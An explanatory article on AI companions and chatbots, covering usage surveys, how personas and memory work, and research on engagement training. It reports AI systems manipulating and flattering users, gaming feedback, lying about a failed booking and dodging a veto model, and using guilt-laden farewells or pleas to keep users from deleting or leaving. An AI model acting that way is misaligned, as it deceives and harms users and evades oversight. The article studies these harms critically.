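# Oversight and control of AI companions and chatbots

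## What socially interactive AI is and why it is hard to control

Socially interactive AI is artificial intelligence that converses in ways people respond to socially, whether or not anyone markets it as a companion. It includes apps that offer a virtual friend or romantic partner, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT that some people turn to for company, and personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user over days or weeks and can start a conversation themselves. Chatbots have existed for about 60 years, but large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, now allow them to hold open-ended conversations on almost any subject. Millions of people now talk to such systems about their worries, relationships and health.

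Control here means being able to decide what a system does, when it does it and when it stops. People have this control over most of their software. They have less of it over an AI companion, partly because the company that runs it can change it overnight, and partly because people want a companion to say things they haven't specified in advance.

### Products and their users

A companion chatbot is one that can sustain a personal relationship with a user, though statutes define the term differently. The best known are Replika, which offers each user an artificial friend and a choice of relationship status, and Character.AI, where users talk with customizable characters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025. Replika has millions, and in 2022 about half of its users had a romantic relationship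 with the chatbot. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that Character.AI users spent four times as long in conversation as ChatGPT users did. Smaller companies sell to narrower groups. Wysa guides anxious users through therapeutic exercises, and SeniorTalk starts conversations with older people who may be lonely.

The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not design them for companionship, but these chatbots write in a conversational tone, tailor replies to what the user has said before, and often carry on when the talk turns emotional or intimate. The same product can therefore be a tool for one person and a confidant for another, or both for the same person. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a young person who is learning to code from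 an AI tutor and begins telling it private troubles in the hope of support. The learner starts using the tutor as a counselor without anyone changing a setting or the company deciding that it should have that role.

Personal agents can act for their users as well as talk to them. Manzini and colleagues describe an advanced assistant as one that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more areas of life and over an extended period. An agent that monitors an inbox will routinely message its user first, such as when a flight is late or a reply comes in, and no technical barrier stops a provider (the company that offers the system) from adding a friendly check-in. People may also come to rely on such an agent for everyday tasks, which would make it harder to give up than a chat app.

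Figures on chatbot use are easy to misread because most count any use and only a few count companionship. The best source for adults is *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 Americans. Two Pew Research Center charts drawn from it, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) and *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), break the answers down by purpose and by age. Several surveys cover teenagers, but they asked different questions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 teens and their parents in autumn 2025. More recent numbers come from HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) and the Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), a statement by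 a mental health charity about its own survey of students.

| Americans surveyed | Use the question covered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | Any chatbot use | About half | Gottfried and colleagues |
| All adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| All adults | Companionship | 4% | Pew Research Center |
| Adults under 30 | Emotional support or advice | 20% | Pew Research Center |
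| Adults under 30 | Companionship | 7% | Pew Research Center |
| Teens 13–17 | Any chatbot use | 64% | McClain and colleagues |
| Teens 13–17 | Casual conversation | 16% | McClain and colleagues |
| Teens 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| Ages 12–21 | Help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% | HealthDay |
| Middle and high school students | Use when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half | The Jed Foundation |

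The figures for young people range from 12% to more than half. Some of that range reflects growth, since the 19.2% figure was 13.1% in a survey a year earlier, but most of it probably comes from how the questions were worded. Teenagers report a conversation as emotional support only if they think of it that way, whereas the Jed Foundation's question covers anyone who opens a chatbot while stressed. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old describes repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive a chemistry test. That is certainly more than homework help, but it may not be companionship. The firmest figure available for companionship in the strict sense is 4% of adults, or roughly ten million people.

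In a national survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, 77% of teens had used AI in their free time and 47% did so weekly, but only 11% of the teen users said they enjoyed it a lot (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026).

### How a language model becomes a lasting character

A language model takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what should come next. By itself, it has no character and no past. After basic training, developers usually adjust the model by rewarding replies that people prefer, which gives it a helpful, agreeable manner. To turn the model into a companion, a provider adds a few fairly simple parts.

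The first is a persona instruction, which is text placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. It might describe a woman called Maya who teases her friends and loves old films. The model then continues the text as Maya would. The second is stored memory. Software saves facts from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads before replying. The third is notifications. A timer or some other trigger runs the model when the user has written nothing and sends the result to the user's phone.

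Suppose a user tells Maya, a companion chatbot, on Tuesday evening that she has a job interview on Friday. The software stores a one-line note. At noon on Friday, a timer runs the model with its persona instruction, the note and a command to write something short, and the user gets a message from Maya asking how the interview went. It may seem to her that somebody remembered, although no process used the note between Tuesday and Friday.

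Kirk and colleagues take from social psychology three features that people look for in a close relationship: each party's actions affect the other, neither party is replaceable, and past exchanges shape later ones. A persona and a memory do much to create the appearance of all three, because a chatbot that has stored two years of someone's confidences is hard to replace with a new one. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues wrote that most conversations with AI still started afresh each time. By August 2026, the Congressional Research Service was listing recall of earlier questions among the ordinary features of general-purpose chatbots.

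The provider hosts all of these parts, though the user may be able to edit some of them. If the company rewrites the instruction or swaps the underlying model, the user's friend changes. Manzini and colleagues report that when Replika's provider withdrew some of the companions' features, users said on social media that they had lost a best friend, or that their partner had "got a lobotomy".

### Why people respond socially to software

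In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and answered from a script, often turning the person's own words into a question. In the story that made it famous, retold by Kirk and colleagues, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, began typing to it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding and feeling into a program's text on very little evidence.

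The secretary knew what ELIZA was, probably better than anyone except its author, and still wanted privacy. So a mistaken belief that the machine is human cannot be the cause of the effect.

Research from the 1990s by Clifford Nass and colleagues offers a better explanation, and Kirk and colleagues build on it. People respond socially to a technology when it gives social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and when they perceive it as the source of a message instead of a channel for someone else's. People in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones without treating them as friends, because a phone mostly passes on what other people have said. A recommendation algorithm may hold a detailed record of someone's tastes, but it gives no social cues. A chatbot meets both conditions from its first message. Nass's experiments used far cruder computers than today's, yet people still preferred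 machines that flattered them and seemed to match their own personality. Kirk and colleagues connect this with evidence that the brain's reward system reacts to being liked or understood much as it does to material rewards.

Most of this research comes from single laboratory sessions, which is a weakness because people use companions for months. For longer-term effects, Kirk and colleagues rely partly on personal testimony. They quote a blogger who had no wish to fall in love with a chatbot, talked to it for hours at a stretch, and was dismayed to find it better company than nearly everyone else. One person's account cannot show how common the experience is, but it does show the response building over time in someone who already knew they were talking to an AI and would have learned nothing from a label saying so.

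### Artificial sociality and banal deception

*Artificial Sociality* (Natale and Depounti, 2024) defines artificial sociality as the appearance of social behavior in a machine. Developers gather data on how people behave with one another, then use what they learn to build systems that talk with users. Natale and Depounti stress the word "appearance" because human sociality involves recognizing and sharing another person's feelings. With a chatbot, any empathy comes only from the user, who also gives the messages their social meaning.

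They argue that deception is therefore built into these systems. Most discussion of AI and deception concerns unusual cases, such as that of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Natale uses the term "banal deception" for the everyday kind, which is so much a part of a product that users either miss it or would not call it deception. Designers choose a voice assistant's tone and apparent gender to bring out particular reactions, and writers script its jokes to sound improvised. These choices are meant to give people the sense of a presence that continues from day to day, and they work even on people who know that Siri is software.

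Users who know that a chatbot is a program can still be deceived about what its behaviour means. The woman with the job interview knows this about Maya, but she can still take the Friday message as a sign that Maya had been thinking about her. Natale and Depounti think it is impossible to remove all such deception, and they ask designers to judge each humanlike feature by its effect on users. A humanlike voice, for example, made it easier for people to fit voice assistants into their homes. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues similarly argue in *All Too Human* that the effects of humanlike design are often benign, but that an emotional bond can lead people to rely on a system too heavily and lose some of their privacy and autonomy.

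### Giving up control to get the benefit

Natale and Depounti begin their argument about control with a view they would like to accept, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's claim that automation need not reduce human control. Engineers had long assumed that more automation meant less control. Yet elevators, modern cameras and washing machines are highly automated, and each does what its user wants when its user wants it. Shneiderman holds that designers can and should build AI the same way, with high levels of both automation and control.

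In one sense, Replika's users are in charge, since they open the app for comfort or entertainment and get it. But although they can call up its encouraging scripts, the avatar also sends these unasked so that it seems spontaneous. The scripts are modeled on cognitive behavioral therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. The avatar also brings up its own topics and sometimes gives odd or extravagant answers, because people associate unpredictability with a mind. Siri, by contrast, waits for someone to say "Hey Siri".

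Natale and Depounti use the sociologist Elena Esposito's phrase "virtual contingency" to describe how developers program a machine to behave unpredictably within limits they have set. The user's emotional reward depends on this unpredictability. An avatar whose every move the user had dictated would not seem to have a personality, and its kindness would give little comfort. So the user has to give up some control to get what the app offers. An elevator, by contrast, is useful because it goes to the floor the passenger chooses. Studies of Replika's users find that they want a companion that acts on its own but that they can also customize.

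The argument is good, but it is easy to draw too much from it. Natale and Depounti write in their closing pages that full control escapes the user, but a page earlier they treat it as an open question whether automated sociality can go together with a high degree of control. The earlier position is better supported. Spontaneity requires only that the user not control what the app says next. The user can still decide how often the app sends messages, at what hours, what it stores, and how easily it can be deleted. A person could forbid all messages after ten at night and still be surprised by the ones that arrive at noon. Shneiderman's position therefore holds for these decisions, and if an app does not let users make them, the reason is something other than spontaneity.

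Defenders of companion apps make a more basic reply: users know all this and want it. They choose the app, name the avatar and set the relationship status. People give the same kind of control to novelists and friends, and nobody calls it a problem. There is also evidence that many users feel firmly in command. *Servant by default* (2023) analyzed answers from 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Amazon's Alexa and found that they saw the relationship more as one between master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship.

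That last finding helps less than it seems to, because Alexa carries out commands, and Natale and Depounti already grant that voice assistants fit Shneiderman's model better than Replika does. The comparison with friends is harder to answer, but a friend's spontaneity is their own, whereas a company can adjust a companion app's spontaneity, measure the results and adjust it again. The control that a Replika user gives up therefore goes to the company. Manzini and colleagues similarly say that every relationship between a person and a machine includes a third party, the people who build the machine.

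Whether the user's choice settles the matter depends on how well it meets the conditions for consent. Manzini and colleagues borrow a standard test from medical ethics, under which consent counts only if the person is capable of giving it, is free of control by others, and knows the relevant facts. An adult who pays for a romantic companion and knows roughly how it works may well pass this test, but a nine-year-old does not. The student who went to a coding tutor and ended up confiding in it never decided whether to have a companion, and the blogger would have said no if asked at the start. People also consent to the product as it is at the time, and the provider can change it the following week. The reply is therefore strong for some users of dedicated companion apps, but much weaker for people who drift into a relationship with a general-purpose chatbot.

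### Preferences that the system helped to form

Relying entirely on users' choices is also a problem because three months of daily conversation with a chatbot may change what they want.

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people want it to do. The usual approach is to specify human goals for the system to pursue, then check whether it meets them. This assumes that the goals are settled beforehand and independent of the system. Neither assumption holds in a long relationship, because the system influences both the user's preferences and the user's judgment of how well it is doing. Kirk and colleagues use the term socioaffective alignment for the attempt to align a system with human goals while taking into account that the system and the user influence each other. Preference change is also a formal problem in training, with its own literature.

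In a hypothetical case, a shy man starts using a companion to practice small talk because he wants to meet people. The companion is patient, always available, and acts interested in him. Six months later, he would rather talk to it than to anyone else, and he says so when he rates the app. By the ordinary test, the system is perfectly aligned because it gives him what he now prefers. But the system helped create that preference, and the test does not measure whether it served his original wish to meet people.

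Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for the harmful version of this. In reward hacking, an AI system scores well on its assigned objective by means its designers never intended. The textbook example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, the system uses relational cues, such as flattery or displays of attachment, to shift what users want and how they see things. This produces longer conversations, more personal disclosure or higher ratings at the expense of users' long-term well-being. Some Replika chatbots, for instance, tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Kirk and colleagues think the effect may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because then there is no adversary to look for.

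They describe tensions within the individual user, each tied to a basic psychological need, but do not offer a rule for telling good influence from bad.

One conflict is between a person's present and future interests. A companion that supplies whatever the user wants right now may leave the user no better at anything, and people need a sense of competence. Kirk and colleagues suggest deliberate friction, meaning small obstacles that nudge people to try a task themselves before asking for help. But someone has to decide how much discomfort now is justified by a later benefit, and if the provider decides, that is a form of paternalism.

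A personal AI assistant can support autonomy by helping people who are overwhelmed by information make decisions that are more truly their own. But feeling close to the assistant also makes its advice harder to resist, since people more readily take advice from those they feel close to and similar to.

The last is between AI and human relationships. A companion can relieve loneliness, but because it demands no compromise, it can also make other people seem like hard work. Lonely people tend to form stronger attachments to AI, which could start a cycle in which the attachment displaces human relationships and leaves them lonelier. Kirk and colleagues present this as a possibility, and how often it happens is a question for the studies that measure effects on users.

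The framework's weak point is that friends, teachers and spouses also change people's preferences, and mostly nobody objects. Kirk and colleagues admit that separating legitimate change from undue influence is hard in practice. The closest they come to a test is asking about dynamics that users "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". That would identify a good deal of manipulation, but it is hard to apply to the shy man, who might sincerely endorse his new life after six months. Whether to trust his judgment now or his judgment in the first week is an old philosophical question about adaptive preferences, and a company with an interest in the answer is poorly placed to settle it.

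### Who holds control

"Human control" of these systems can mean control by at least four different parties, and they do not want the same things.

Users have the most immediate control because they decide what to type, whether to reply, and when to close the app. They see the whole conversation but usually not the persona instruction or the training behind it. If Kirk and colleagues are right, users' judgment is also what is most exposed to the system's influence.

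The provider controls nearly everything else, from the model to the timing of notifications, but it writes general settings for millions of conversations it will never read. Manzini and colleagues doubt that developers can make a general assistant safe for every relationship a user might set up with it. Even simple rules can fail. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36% of nine-year-olds had used one. The provider also has its own interests. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and "never criticises you".

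The state acts mostly through the provider. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing its lack of age checks and replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. Such an order can stop a service nationwide, but it affects users who are coping well and those who are not alike. Legislators also have limited information. The Congressional Research Service warns that much of what is known about these interactions comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves. Public trust is also low. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

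That leaves the family, or a clinician such as a therapist or family doctor. Unlike the company or the state, they know the person and might notice that someone has stopped sleeping or seeing friends. But they often do not know that the conversations exist. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while about half of parents said their teenager did. Among the young people in HealthDay's story who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody. Some of them presumably chose a chatbot because it was private, so a tool that showed those conversations to a parent or therapist would remove part of their reason for using it.

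## How training for approval and engagement shapes social behavior

A provider cannot write a chatbot's replies in advance, so it controls them indirectly by choosing which kinds of reply to reward. Much of the evidence it uses comes from users. The provider counts a thumbs-up, a message back, or a return to the app the next day as a sign that the last reply was good. That is a reasonable guess when a person wants help with a spreadsheet, but less so when the person is lonely or has just quarreled with a sister, because the reply that pleases them may do them no good.

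### From a reaction to a score

Companies collect ratings, which show what users approve of, and engagement data, such as how long users talk and whether they come back. Neither exists for a reply that nobody has read yet, so companies train a second program, the reward model, to predict users' reactions from the text of the conversation.

The developer can then use the reward model's predicted scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. In reply selection, the chatbot stays the same, but it writes several candidate replies each time and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With either method, the developer can use people's reactions to the replies to train the next version of the reward model.

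Suppose a company scores each reply by its helpfulness plus λ times its engagement, where λ is the weight the company chooses to give engagement. A user says goodnight. A plain goodbye scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for engagement, while a reply that makes the user feel guilty about leaving scores 0.6 and 0.7. The totals are 0.8 + 0.2λ and 0.6 + 0.7λ, so the guilt-inducing reply scores higher when λ is above 0.4. At λ = 0.5, for example, it scores 0.95 and the plain goodbye scores 0.90.

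A chatbot can learn to say goodbye in ways that make users feel guilty without anyone at the company intending or even considering it. An engineer who raises λ from 0.3 to 0.5 because usage has gone flat will change how the chatbot says goodnight to every user. Setting λ to zero does not fully solve the problem. If the helpfulness score also comes from users' ratings, and people enjoy hearing that someone will miss them, the guilt-inducing goodbye could still score highest on helpfulness alone.

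### An early case from a companion app

Companies seldom publish how they train chatbots for engagement. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends and fictional characters, did so in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to build a chatbot that would keep people talking and bring them back.

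The developers started with GPT-J, a language model that was small even then, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They took labels from the app's conversation logs instead of paying people to rate replies. One label, based on conversation length, counted the last reply before a user left as a failure and every earlier reply as a success. Another used the button for requesting a different reply, on the assumption that anyone who pressed it was dissatisfied. They also tried star ratings, which helped less. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, and for each turn the chatbot generated four candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score.

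When training labels chatbot replies by how long the conversation continues, a kind goodbye to someone who needs to sleep counts as a failure because the user leaves after it. Training can therefore favor replies that make users feel guilty about leaving.

Irvine and colleagues tested the method by randomly giving some users the chatbot with a reward model and others the same chatbot without one. With 12 million logged replies as training data, the conversation-length label made the average conversation about 51% longer. (The abstract claims up to 70%, but the largest figure in the results is about 54%, and part of that came from using a different chatbot.) They also followed groups of new users for thirty days:

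| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A small model and free labels were enough to lengthen conversations and bring more new users back, in trials with at least 10,000 people in each group. The method only selected among the chatbot's own replies, so every message it sent was one it might have written anyway. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, and Irvine and colleagues described their work as a first step toward it. They measured conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and return visits, but not how users were doing away from the app.

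### When the system can change its own judge

Training a reward model relies on the assumption that users' preferences already exist. That assumption failed for the shy man who came to prefer his companion to other people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of what goes wrong in such cases.

In the standard mathematical model, a system takes an action in each of a series of situations, and a fixed reward function R scores each result. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ (theta) stands for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside situation, so an instruction to maximize reward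 is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use for scoring. If no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the choice of policy can't be settled by mathematics alone.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose each step is scored by what Bob thinks at that step. The first exposure scores −100 because he hates it, and each later one scores +100 because by then he likes it. After three steps the total is +100, and over any period longer than two steps the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues show that recommendation systems trained with reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly use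 this kind of scoring, and a companion trained on daily engagement would too.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences solves the problem in this case. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist when he started using the system, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues give the similar case of a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses his unhealthy habits of thought. Scoring by Charlie's original preferences would lead the chatbot to encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

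"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Each one either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. A formula also can't distinguish corruption from growth. The numbers could be exactly the same for a system that leads a user to love conspiracy theories and one that leads him to love difficult music, though most people would be pleased for him in the second case.

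This argument is about incentives, and a real system may be too weak to learn the policy they favor. Experiments would have to test whether one does.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, because running the experiment on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. The main chatbot was a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and rated it, and training then made the replies they liked more likely.

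Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal and would reward encouragement. In another setting, users asked it to book travel with a tool that always failed. Admitting the failure earned bad ratings, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a poor idea.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad replies. This is unrealistic for settings like therapy, where many people would value hearing a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues added users who gave sensible ratings, until only 2% of users rewarded bad replies. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. After this training, it scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy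 and toxicity.

The fixes tested only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the behavior in the therapy setting. Having a second model veto harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

The susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, and real users don't come with such descriptions. But the effect persisted when Williams and colleagues removed the explicit hints, and a companion that stores what a user confides has plenty of other information about whether that user is susceptible. A bigger limitation is that no people took part in the study. Later evidence partly addresses this. It includes a case in which real users' ratings affected a widely used product,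 and experiments on whether people prefer replies that mislead them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, all of which can feed a delusional spiral.

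OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As in the example of the two goodbyes, giving weight to a new term can change which reply scores highest, even if the old terms stay the same.

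Before OpenAI released the update, tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users went well. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' concerns. Its user trials look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measure much the same thing that the new signal had trained the model to increase, so a model that had become better at pleasing people was likely to do well.

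By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good, and to let volunteers try some updates first.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would probably have caught flattery that went wrong within a weekend, but it is less reassuring as a general rule. Carroll and colleagues find that, under weak conditions, a system that maximizes people's moment-by-moment rewards over a long enough period will always have an incentive to influence them, because changing them has more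 time to increase their rewards. Shorter periods create different incentives.

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures, so the effect of the thumbs signal cannot be isolated. The episode does show that a leading company could release a markedly more sycophantic model without any of its formal tests flagging the problem, even though the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and says it did not intend the result.

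### Sycophancy, quarrels and trust

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people neither recognized flattery nor rated it lower, which makes the flattery matter more.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that on average the models did so 49% more often than human advisers. Some prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The technology news site The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which someone had left their trash hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their trash home, but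 GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". The models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since trained against sycophancy, so the percentages may not describe current products.

Three experiments tested the effects on people. In two of them, 804 and 801 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

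| Effect of the sycophantic reply, compared with the critical one | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make repairs | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. One likely reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

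People also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they trusted the flattering chatbot's competence and morals more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Quality ratings and return visits are both used in training. People gave their answers within minutes, long before an unrepaired quarrel could have harmed them.

The replies swayed people's judgment of the dispute equally whether their tone was warmer or more mechanical. People trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it than when they were told a human had, but it swayed them just as much.

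These comparisons have no neutral condition. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that the researchers instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The figures therefore show the difference between a chatbot that sides with the user and one that criticizes them, and some of that difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite than they would have been on their own. The researchers did look for a middle position, but participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The word "dependence" in the title is also too strong, since the researchers measured only a stated willingness to come back, in a single session.

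### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some companion apps try to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and among some of the longest conversations, more than half did. People who could simply close the app often say they are leaving first, which gives the software a chance to respond.

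De Freitas and colleagues then collected 200 replies to a farewell from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying that it had to go, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Two of the researchers read each reply and looked for six tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, or acting hurt. They found at least one tactic in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none in the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish. These were all first conversations, so a long relationship with the user cannot explain the replies.

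To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes, then say goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative messages modeled on the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative messages in a short exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

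| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
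| Begs, saying it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five messages kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The message hinting at one more thing worked by making people curious, while the pushier ones made people angry enough to write back. Guilt explained little of the extra time, and enjoyment explained none. In a sample of those who replied, about 75% repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough". A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the curiosity message worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

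Some of this effect is ordinary turn-taking. It makes sense that people stayed longer after "I want to say one more thing" than after "Goodbye and take care," because the first message invites a reply instead of closing the conversation. An extra minute and a half is also a small harm by itself, and the participants were paid volunteers with no attachment to the companion. The finding still matters because people stayed after deciding to leave, and an app can repeat the tactic every night.

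### Observed behavior and company intent

De Freitas and colleagues recorded the apps' replies in their audit but leave open whether those replies came from optimization, developers' instructions or some side effect of training. At points, though, they write as if the apps' makers had chosen these tactics to keep people online.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces each trait of a companion back to possible causes and forward to possible harms, and treats every link as a hypothesis to test. It defines harm as leaving a person worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Besides training for engagement and commercial pressure, the possible causes include training text that contains the trait, short design cycles, and the wish to make a character believable.

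Knox and colleagues analyze four traits of AI companions in detail. One is that the relationship has no natural end. People move away, grow apart or die, but a companion stays available as long as its provider keeps it running. They quote a Replika user who came to worry about what would happen to the companion if its owner could no longer talk to it. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, had a gentle ending in which they found a partner and left home, which was easier on children than watching them die. The other three traits are that the company can discontinue the companion, that the companion can seem anxious about being abandoned, and that it can make people feel protective of it.

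A companion that begs its user to stay seems anxious about being abandoned, but outsiders can't tell from the message which of the listed causes produced it. The companion might have learned to beg from novels, which are full of lovers who do so and which Chai used to train its early chatbot. An instruction to play a devoted girlfriend might be enough, even without engagement training. A reward model like Chai's, which counts every departure as a failure, might also produce the begging, or a manager might have asked for it.

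Chai had published a method for maximizing engagement two years before the audit, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that gave any. Its system may have changed in between, and the audit doesn't establish why the rate was low. Flourish gave no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion can say goodbye decently. But it differs from the other apps in its purpose, corporate form and way of making money, so its result doesn't show which of these matters.

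Intent is better documented in other cases. Irvine and colleagues state that they wanted longer conversations and more returning users, but not that they wanted anyone to feel guilty. OpenAI says it intended user feedback to improve its model, but the result was flattery. Showing that a company meant to manipulate people would require its persona instructions, reward settings or internal test results. A company that has seen an audit like this one and changes nothing is in a different position from one that never checked, whatever its original purpose.

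### Whether people return because the product is good

Companies can reply that people come back to things they value. A user who returns to a companion every evening may be getting comfort or fun from it, and a firm that ignored this would build worse products. Chai's experiment gives this argument some support. The reward model designed to avoid unsatisfactory replies hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back twice as many additional users as the one designed to keep people talking. On that evidence, a company that wants to retain users should improve its replies before trying to prolong conversations.

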